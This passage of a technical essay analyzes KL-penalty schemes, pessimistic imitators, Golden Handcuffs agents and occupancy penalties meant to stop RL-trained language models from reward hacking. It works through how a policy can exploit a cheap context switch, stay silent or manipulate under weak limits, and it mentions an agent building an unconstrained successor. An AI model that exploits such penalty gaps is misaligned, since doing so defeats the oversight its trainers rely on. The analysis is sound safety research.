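Averaging over the policy's actions and adding up the steps gives

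KL(policy || imitator) ≥ KL(policy || demonstrator)

Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The earlier bound on rare events can use the demonstrator's probability for the event instead of the reference model's. If the demonstrator would never do something, no policy with a finite KL will do it either.

The first of this guarantee's two main conditions is that the true demonstrator is one of the imitator's hypotheses. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* notes that this is often unrealistic, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. It suggests that a close approximation might be enough, but doesn't prove it.

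Second, the true demonstrator has to stay among the kept hypotheses. If its starting weight is *w*, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/*w*. With a starting weight of one in a million, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires an α of 10^(−8). The paper gives no general method for estimating *w*.

The "demonstrator" is whatever process chose the actions in the training data, so the guarantee doesn't stop a policy from copying the rude butler or the blank turns in broken transcripts.

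### Whose actions count as evidence

The earlier mixture of two sources shows what else the guarantee needs. H (weight 98%) replies "ok" on one turn in a thousand, and S (2%) always does. With α at 0.01, the imitator keeps both sources and gives "ok" the lower of their two probabilities, 0.001. The policy's first "ok" therefore adds 6.91 nats to the KL divergence.

What happens next depends on whether the imitator counts that "ok" as evidence about the demonstrator:

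| The policy's "ok" | Weight of H beforehand, if the policy's actions count | KL added, if they count | KL added, if only the demonstrator's actions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 98% | 6.91 nats | 6.91 |
| 2nd | 4.7% | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| 3rd | 0.005% | 0 | 6.91 |
| 4th to 1,000th, together | less than 0.00001% | 0 | 6,887 |

If the policy's actions count as evidence, two replies push the weight of H below α. The imitator then drops H and takes the minimum over S alone. The whole run adds 13.8 nats of KL, which is more than the 3.91 nats under the ordinary mixture but still within a 20-nat limit. Lowering α hardly helps, because making it a thousand times smaller only forces the policy to write one more high-KL "ok" before the rest add no KL.

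If the imitator updates its weights only on the demonstrator's actions, the policy's actions can't shift those weights away from H, so 1,000 replies add 6,908 nats to the KL divergence.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* uses the rule that blocks the switch, including an action's probability in the formula for the weights only if the demonstrator chose that action. The proof that the true demonstrator stays among the kept hypotheses depends on this rule, because the proof shows that 1 divided by the true demonstrator's weight doesn't rise on average.

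In the example, suppose H is the true demonstrator, so the number starts at 1/0.98, or 1.0204. When the imitator asks for help, H gives an ordinary reply with probability 0.999, which rules out S and lowers the number to 1. With probability 0.001, H writes "ok" and the number rises to 21.4. The average is still 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 21.4 = 1.0204. A positive number that starts at 1/*w* and never rises on average has at most an α/*w* chance of ever reaching 1/α. The weights don't change on steps where the policy acts, so this bound holds whatever the policy does there.

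Cohen and colleagues define the weights differently when they turn the imitator into a reference model. Their formula conditions on the whole history, including the policy's actions, but they cite the earlier theorem for the claim that the true demonstrator stays in the set with high probability. Under that formula, the claim holds for histories that the demonstrator writes. H writes two "ok"s in a row only one time in a million, so the claim can fail in that case and still hold with high probability. But a policy can write them every time at a KL of 13.8 nats, so the guarantee needs the 2022 rule to hold against an optimizer.

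Under that rule, ordinary replies also have probability zero for as long as the imitator keeps S, because S never writes one. At the start of the example, the policy can either write "ok", with a KL penalty of 6.91 nats, or ask the demonstrator for help. If it asks, one ordinary reply from the demonstrator rules out S, and the policy can then talk like H with no further penalty.

### How often it asks for help

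Let θ be the probability that the imitator asks for help at a given step. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that the expected sum of θ³ over an infinite future is at most

(number of possible actions) × (24/*w* + 12) / α³

Because the sum of the cubes of θ is finite, θ has to shrink toward zero, but the requests may never stop. For example, if θ were 1/√*t* at step *t*, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, while the expected number of requests would reach about 2,000 after a million steps and keep growing.

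The paper also includes a small simulation. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the employee says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The imitator isn't told these 12 probabilities, so it has 3^12, or 531,441, hypotheses. A client quits once the recommendations are at least 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the correct one.

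With α at 10^(−14), the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so the employee made roughly 4% of the recommendations. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50, which is far too high to be informative about a run of this length. The simulation was also favorable to the imitator, because the true employee was one of the imitator's hypotheses.

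In the worst case, the number of requests can be enormous, growing in proportion to 1/*w*. Paul Christiano gave an example in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen's 2021 forum post about the imitator. There are *N* equally likely hypotheses and *N* decisions. Each wrong hypothesis disagrees with the right one at a different decision, and at one unknown decision all the wrong hypotheses agree on something catastrophic. The imitator therefore has to ask at every decision.

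Cohen accepted this and added that the proven bound was even worse, but called the case preposterous as a model of the real world. He argued that most wrong hypotheses would fail early and together, so a modest amount of data would remove them. Vanessa Kosoy then sketched a method whose number of requests depends mainly on the ratio of the weight on treacherous hypotheses to the weight on the true one. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for predictable demonstrators, but thought the ratio might be 2^100 or more, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure it.

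Disagreement among the hypotheses also uses up the KL budget. If the minimum probabilities sum to *s*, a policy that always acts itself adds at least ln(1/*s*) nats at that step, however sensible the action. When *s* is 0.99, that is about 0.01 nats, and 1,000 such steps use up a 10-nat budget. The policy can avoid this by leaving some turns to the demonstrator, so Cohen and colleagues let it decline to act. They suggest giving interrupted episodes zero utility so that it acts whenever its budget allows.

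### Nobody has built one at scale

The exact imitator has to track every hypothesis in its class, which is intractable if the class is rich enough to include a model of a person. Cohen and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their work. They ran no experiments with a pessimistic reference model, but they hope their results will motivate a major industry effort to train one.

An obvious way to approximate such a reference model is to train an ensemble of networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives each token. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Five networks trained on the same transcripts may well make the same mistake, and taking the minimum would not correct it.

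An ensemble of ordinary language models would also break the rule about evidence, since each network adjusts its predictions to the policy's tokens. Suppose that after several blank turns, five networks give another blank turn probabilities between 90% and 95%. The minimum is 90%, so staying silent adds about 0.1 nats per turn to the KL penalty. To follow the rule, the networks would have to distinguish the policy's tokens from the demonstrator's and not treat the policy's tokens as evidence about the demonstrator.

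Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a related proposal in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They also search for hypotheses that are cautious but still plausible, to limit the probability of harm. Their paper is also theoretical and ends with open problems in developing practical guardrails.

### Is a human-like policy useful enough?

Even if a pessimistic imitator works, it might keep a policy too close to human behavior. One commenter on a forum page about Cohen and colleagues' paper objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. The commenter argued that designers would then need a more direct definition of good and bad.

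Johnston replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to future ones can probably extrapolate from past normal behavior too, though normal behavior isn't necessarily safe. The answer was that rewards generalize further than behavior. People could sensibly reward an AI for winning at chess or curing malaria, even if it took some steps they would never take.

A policy can still achieve some superhuman results under a KL penalty. With 10 nats of KL divergence, it can always perform as well as the best one in 22,026 human attempts. A cure for malaria probably needs more. If it takes 100 steps, each requiring an idea that people would have only one time in ten, the total is about 230 nats.

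A budget of 230 nats is far less dangerous with a pessimistic reference model than with an ordinary one, because it would allow 33 of the strange "ok" replies instead of an unlimited number. But it would also let the policy commit, with certainty, a single drastic act that a person would commit with probability *e*^(−230). So the objection is strongest for work that needs many unusual steps, and a pessimistic reference model only partly answers it. Cohen and colleagues aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and say they have no route to the best possible performance.

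### Golden Handcuffs

One way to allow more unusual work is to drop the KL penalty and make the agent averse to novelty instead. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent that maximizes its worst-case expected reward over a set of world models and sometimes defers to a human mentor. They argued informally that it should modestly outperform its mentor, because an agent with no pessimism would be close to optimal and a little pessimism shouldn't make performance collapse suddenly. However, an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer and be useless.

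Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a simpler agent in April 2026. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world model allows for rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose, hence the name "Golden Handcuffs".

Suppose *L* is 999 and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 per step from carrying on as usual. A new scheme would most likely earn the full reward of 1 per step, but the agent sees a 0.1% chance that it leads to −999 per step forever. The scheme's expected reward per step is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 999, or zero, so the agent carries on as usual.

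If even the best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action. With *L* at 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to make the agent defer to a mentor. Mentors can be people or trusted AI policies. They also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from strategies it wouldn't have tried.

#### What its two theorems guarantee

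The safety theorem uses the twin construction to constrain the optimizer. For any moment that a short program can pick out, the world model includes a hypothesis that agrees with the past and predicts a reward of −*L* from then on. The shorter the program, the more weight that hypothesis has. If *L* is at least 2^(K(E) + *C*), where *C* is a constant, the optimizer never takes an action that brings about the event E before a mentor has.

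For example, "the teacher has left three turns in a row blank" has a short description. If *L* is large enough, the agent can't be the first to fall silent, whatever the reward. A single silence from a mentor doesn't allow the agent to copy the behavior either. If *L* is 1,000 times the minimum for this event, the theorem guarantees that the agent won't cause it until it has already happened at least 36 times. No reference model predicts more silence and so lowers the KL penalty for it, and a much longer silence would be a new event with its own short description.

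The capability theorem limits how often the agent's expected future reward falls more than a small margin below the best mentor's. The number of such steps grows only slightly faster than *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of steps so far, so over time the agent matches or beats its mentors at almost every step.

"Over time" can mean a very long time. The theorem sets the chance of starting a random mentor period at *t*^(−1/3) and lengthens the periods as *t* grows. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), the schedule works out as follows:

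| Step | Chance of starting a mentor period | Length of the period | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4.4% |

These figures leave out the safety handovers. The expected number of handovers is at most *L*/(1 − γ) × ln(1/*w*), where γ is the discount factor and *w* is the starting weight of the true world. Each extra bit in the description of a forbidden event doubles the required *L*, which also doubles this limit on handovers.

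#### Where it falls short

The agent is uncomputable, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They say a version restricted to events a program can check quickly would still be very slow. They are more hopeful about neural networks, since other researchers have already trained them to be pessimistic for a different purpose. But they think only experiments can show whether some value of *L* gives both safety and useful performance.

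The handcuffs can block good new events as well as bad ones. If no mentor can cure malaria and "malaria is cured" has a short description, a large *L* stops the agent from taking the action that completes the cure. The usefulness objection therefore applies here too, though for a different reason. The agent may use unusual methods as long as they don't trigger simple new events, whereas a KL penalty discourages unusual methods even when the result is familiar.

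The protection is weaker against disasters that take many bits to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that if the mentors are short programs, "an action no mentor would take" is a simple event, so the agent never takes such an action. But human mentors aren't short programs, and if describing one took a million bits, covering that event this way would require an *L* of at least about 2^1,000,000.

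The mentors also have to be safe in situations they didn't create, because a mentor may take over halfway through a plan and the guarantee doesn't cover a disaster that the mentor then causes. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor could then take control of the original agent and still be unable to stop the successor.

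## Penalties on unusual contexts and other changes to the charge

Developers could also keep an ordinary reference model and change how they calculate the penalty. The silent teacher's later turns added very little KL, but a penalty based on how often the policy is in each context might keep growing for as long as the teacher stayed silent.

### Counting the states a policy visits

A *state* is the situation in which an agent acts, such as the positions and speeds of the cars on a road. A policy's *occupancy measure* gives the share of its time that it spends in each state, or in each combination of a state and an action. Later steps usually count for less, by a discount factor γ:

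occupancy(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × sum over steps *t* of γ^*t* × probability of being in state *s* and taking action *a* at step *t*

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing the difference between the policy's occupancy measure and the reference policy's. They argue that a penalty on action probabilities can miss large changes in the states a policy reaches, and prove it with a small artificial environment. Part of that environment works like a one-way door. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy has a 1% chance of going through the door at each step, and the trained policy has a 2% chance. The KL at each step in front of the door is only 0.004 nats, but the share of time spent behind it rises from 50% to 67%. The faulty reward is higher behind the door and the true reward is higher in front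 of it, so this shift raises the faulty reward and lowers the true one.

With γ at 0.999 and chances of 0.1% and 0.2%, the same shift requires only a tenth of the KL per step. The theorem therefore applies to any fixed scaling of the penalty, because a long enough horizon makes the penalty too small to matter. But the theorem assumes the penalty is averaged over time. If designers sum the discounted KL instead, the total is about 0.13 nats in both versions of the world, so a longer horizon doesn't make the penalty negligible.

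### Traffic, insulin, lockdowns and tomatoes

Laidlaw and colleagues tested occupancy penalties in four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, trained cars merge onto a highway among simulated human drivers. The true reward is for short commutes, but the training reward is the average speed of all cars. Without a penalty, a trained car stops on the ramp forever. Highway traffic then never slows to let anyone merge, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive.

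In another task, the policy doses insulin for a simulated patient, and its reward puts keeping treatment costs low ahead of the patient's health. A third policy sets lockdown levels in a pandemic, and its reward leaves out the political downsides. In the last task, an agent waters tomatoes on a grid, where one square has a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered to the agent.

These tasks have too many states to count, so the researchers trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies, and the KL is the average of that logarithm over the policy's states and actions. They also tried the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average of the ratio itself, minus 1. It grows much faster than the KL when the policy visits states that are rare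 under the reference policy.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Task | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
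| Glucose | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.5 |
| Tomatoes | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.32 | 9.17 |

On glucose, the penalties on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy's score of −72.6, while the occupancy penalties improved on it by about a third. In traffic, all four penalties prevented the disaster on the ramp, which scores about −57, and their results differed little. The researchers used the true reward to pick the best coefficients, which a real designer couldn't do.

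The definition of a state also matters. When the discriminator received states without actions, results improved in the pandemic task, but in the traffic task the chi-squared penalty gave −2.18, barely better than the reference policy's −2.28.

An earlier version of the paper tested whether each kind of KL could detect a policy that was exploiting its reward. In comparisons between a stretch of training with exploitation and one without, the occupancy KL was higher for the stretch with exploitation 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. The KL on actions was higher for that stretch 79% to 98% of the time.

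The researchers also trained a small language model against a weak reward model and used a much larger one as the true reward. They compared KL and chi-squared penalties on whole responses. The median win rates against the starting model were close, at 51.5% for KL and 52.8% for chi-squared. But one of the five KL runs fell to 11.9%, while every chi-squared run stayed between 52% and 54%.

### How each penalty treats a context switch

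None of these tasks had a trigger followed by a long run of cheap behavior, but we can calculate what the penalties would be. Suppose the reference model switches to an unusual context at the first step with probability *p*, and otherwise never enters it. The policy always switches, then copies the reference model for *T* steps. It spends all its time in the unusual context, while the reference model spends a share *p* of its time there. If *p* is 0.001:

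| Penalty | Formula | *T* = 100 | *T* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL added up over actions | ln(1/*p*) | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| KL on occupancy | ln(1/*p*) | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | 1/*p* − 1 | 999 | 999 |
| KL between the state distributions at each step, added up | *T* ln(1/*p*) | 691 | 69,078 |

The occupancy KL rises with time spent in the context, but only up to a ceiling. A policy that switches halfway through the episode adds about 3.1 nats instead of 6.9. If the objective sums the rewards, the gain from switching will exceed any ceiling in a long enough episode. Laidlaw and colleagues average the reward over time, so a switch that gains 0.01 per step counts as 0.01 in an episode of any length, and the penalty stays the same size relative to the gain.

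If the state is the whole text so far, a language model's occupancy KL is the same as the KL developers already use. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this, and the reason is that only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Grouping similar texts into one state, such as "the teacher has been silent for three turns", can't increase the KL, just as grouping episodes into good and bad ones can't. So an occupancy KL would never penalize the silent teacher more than the ordinary KL does. But it could ignore harmless changes of wording, which might let designers use a larger coefficient.

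#### Does chi-squared do better?

A chi-squared limit controls rare events much more tightly than a KL limit. If the chi-squared divergence over whole episodes is at most 1, the policy can produce a one-in-a-million event in at most 0.1% of episodes, compared with 9.5% under a KL limit of 1 nat.

However, chi-squared penalizes steady changes even more heavily. A policy that raises some choice from 10% to 19% at each of 256 tokens has a KL of 9.4 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 4 billion. A context switch with the same KL has a chi-squared divergence of only about 12,000. Among all policies with a given KL, chi-squared is smallest for one that makes a switch certain and then copies the reference model, because the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is then the same in every episode. Over whole texts, chi-squared penalizes every departure from the reference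 model more than KL does, but it penalizes switches less relative to other changes.

The argument for chi-squared comes from a theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues. Suppose the training reward and the true reward have a correlation of 0.9 under the reference policy. If a policy always uses a context that the reference policy visits 0.1% of the time, the training reward must rise by more than 13.8 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in the true reward. For a one-in-a-million context, it must rise by about 436 standard deviations.

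In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider this protection weak against the worst errors in the reward. They train the policy for the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the training reward, and report better worst-case results in five environments. Their objective still contains the chi-squared divergence between occupancies, with a correction that matters little for a rare context. If the training reward in the 0.1% context is 10 standard deviations above average, the earlier theorem allows a true loss of up to 4.2 standard deviations, and theirs allows up to 4.1.

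It is also hard to measure how rare a context is. Laidlaw and colleagues collected 40,000 steps per batch in their traffic runs, so a discriminator would rarely see a state that the reference policy visits one time in a million, and couldn't tell it from one the policy never visits. They also had to clip the discriminator's contribution to the reward, because training failed otherwise. For very rare states, the actual penalty can therefore fall far below 1/*p*.

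#### Counting a token for as long as it stays in the text

The penalty in the table's last row grows with time and is easy to calculate for text. At each step, the KL between the two models' distributions over the text so far is the sum of the KL at every token so far. Adding up these sums over all steps counts each token's KL at its own step and every later one. The training code could therefore multiply each token's KL by the number of tokens left, including the token itself. A trigger of 6.91 nats would then add 6,908 to the penalty at the start of a 1,000-token episode, but 6.91 at the last token.

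Longer episodes would no longer favor a switch. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million switch that gained 0.01 reward per step became worthwhile after 138 steps. With the new penalty and any coefficient above about 0.0007, the penalty would exceed the reward gain at every episode length.

In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to limit how far a policy moves from the slightly older copy that wrote its training text, rather than from a frozen reference model. They show that the possible error from a change at one token grows in proportion to the number of tokens left, so they set tighter limits for early tokens. They also limit the average change over every opening stretch of the response. Their method had the best average scores in their comparisons on competition math problems.

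Weighting by the remaining length isn't very selective, because a policy that spreads its KL evenly over an episode still gets about half the weighted total it would get with all the KL at the start. The weighting mostly acts like a larger coefficient in longer episodes, which designers could get by raising β. It also penalizes useful openings most heavily, such as a plan at the start of an answer. A better teaching method that the reference model would choose one time in a million would get the same penalty as an equally unlikely silence.

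The weighted penalty also stays close to zero when the user creates the unusual context and the reference model then predicts the strange behavior with near certainty, because the policy adds almost no KL for the weight to multiply.

### Banning very unlikely tokens

A simpler fix is to forbid any token to which the reference model gives a probability below, say, 1%. This stops a trigger made of one very unlikely token. But the policy can still choose a sequence of ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each. The whole sequence has a probability of one in ten billion and a KL of 23 nats, yet every token is well above the limit. Once the policy reaches the unusual context, the reference model gives the strange tokens a high probability, so the ban doesn't affect them.

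A 20-nat budget would keep the policy from always taking this path, so a ban works better with a limit on the total. By itself, a 1% ban allows up to 4.6 nats at every token, or 1,179 nats over 256 tokens.

Developers could also discard whole responses from training. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this when a response exceeds a limit on the difference between the policy and the copy that generated the text. The paper argues that clipping tokens one at a time can't control the largest difference in a sequence. If developers measured the difference from the reference model instead, a similar rule could exclude a response with one extreme token. It still wouldn't exclude the ten-token path unless it also limited the total difference across the response.

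A ban on unlikely tokens would block rare names, new terms and surprising steps in a proof, even when they are correct. A 1% ban would also have ruled out the very unlikely tokens that Kim, Jeon and colleagues' method favored when it outperformed GRPO at math.

### Capping the KL at each step

A cap of 0.05 nats per step doesn't prevent an unlikely switch if the policy has many chances to make it. Suppose the switch has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference model. Making it certain in one step would take 9.2 nats, far above the cap, but by the two-action formula, the policy can still switch with a probability of about 1.3% at each step. With 100 chances, it will switch in about 73% of episodes, compared with 1% for the reference model. With 1,000 chances, it will almost always switch, after an average of about 78 steps and with a total KL of about 3.9 nats.

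The cap therefore delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. After the switch, the penalty is 0.001 nats per step, far below the cap. A cap does help against single drastic acts that the policy has only one chance to take, and against strange behavior that the reference model keeps assigning a low probability.

This cap also causes problems when the policy needs to put high probability on one token. If the reference model gives the right digit in a calculation a 10% chance, the policy can raise that to only about 21%, even if it has computed the answer correctly. With five such digits, it would get them all right about 0.04% of the time.

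In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) taught an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. At a few *critical tokens*, the model tended to treat the number as if it were shorter, and getting any of these tokens wrong always made the final answer wrong. The standard KL penalty often pulled the probabilities of the right tokens back to where they had started.

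Vassoyan and colleagues weakened the penalty wherever the reference model was uncertain, and the policy learned much better. A pessimistic imitator does the reverse, withholding probability when it is uncertain. They multiplied the penalty by a measure of the reference model's certainty, from 0 to 1, raised to some power. If the reference model spreads its probability evenly over 100 of 32,000 possible tokens after a trigger, always choosing the same one normally adds 4.61 nats to the penalty. With a power of 10, it would add about 0.013. The change that helps with an eighth digit would therefore also shrink the penalty for singling out one behavior in a context where the reference model is very uncertain about what comes next.

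### Limiting total variation

*Total variation distance* measures how much probability the policy moves from some outcomes to others, regardless of how unlikely the new outcomes were under the reference model. With a limit of 10%, a policy could make a switch in 10% of episodes even if the reference model never would.

Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-optimal actions become more likely than they are under the reference model. This is dangerous if bad behavior earns the highest reward, even when the reference model imitates a trustworthy person perfectly. Suppose a teacher gives a good explanation 90% of the time, a poor one 10% of the time, and never manipulates the student. The reward is 0.6 for a good explanation, 0.3 for a poor one and 1 for manipulation. With a 10% limit, the best policy replaces all the poor explanations with manipulation. Under a KL limit,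 the probability of manipulation stays at zero, so the policy can only increase its reward by giving good explanations more often.

The limit also restricts useful new behavior. A new teaching method could appear in at most 10% of lessons, however good it was, unless the reference model already used it. Raising the limit to 50% would let the policy use the method in up to half of lessons, but it would also allow manipulation in up to half.

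### Penalizing odd summaries

In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, a commenter suggested applying the KL penalty to high-level summaries as well as tokens. The proposal, which remains untested, comes from work on image classifiers, where combining information at several scales can help against deliberately misleading pictures. A silent lesson may look normal token by token, but its summary would be "the teacher says nothing for the whole lesson." The commenter expected strange texts with a low KL to have strange summaries, but wasn't sure that the summaries would also be improbable.

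If the same program summarizes both the policy's texts and the reference model's, the KL between the summaries can't exceed the KL between the texts, so adding it to the penalty would at most double the total. A teacher that has already incurred a penalty of 20 nats by staying silent would incur at most 20 more, and the lesson could still go on indefinitely.

To make the penalty grow, designers would have to score each part of a conversation without the policy's earlier turns in the scorer's context. Suppose they divide a lesson into 20 parts, and in each part the scorer assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the teacher saying nothing. A silent lesson then adds 138 nats to the penalty instead of 6.9, because the earlier blank turns no longer raise the probability of the later ones.

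But some behavior is sensible only because of what came before, such as silence during an exercise that the teacher has announced. The scorer would need access to the user's requests and any legitimate plans, but a policy might then learn to write false plans that excuse what follows. A new and better teaching method would also get a new penalty in every part of the lesson, even after the student had clearly begun to benefit.

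The closest experimental evidence comes from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which uses a reward model's compressed internal representation of each response instead of a written summary. The paper measures how far a response is from the fine-tuned starting model's average response, relative to how much that model's responses normally vary. Responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward were consistently much farther away than normal ones. This baseline is fixed in advance, so a policy can't shift it by filling the context with strange text. But an unusually good response can also be far from the average, and distance alone doesn't distinguish it from one that exploits the reward.
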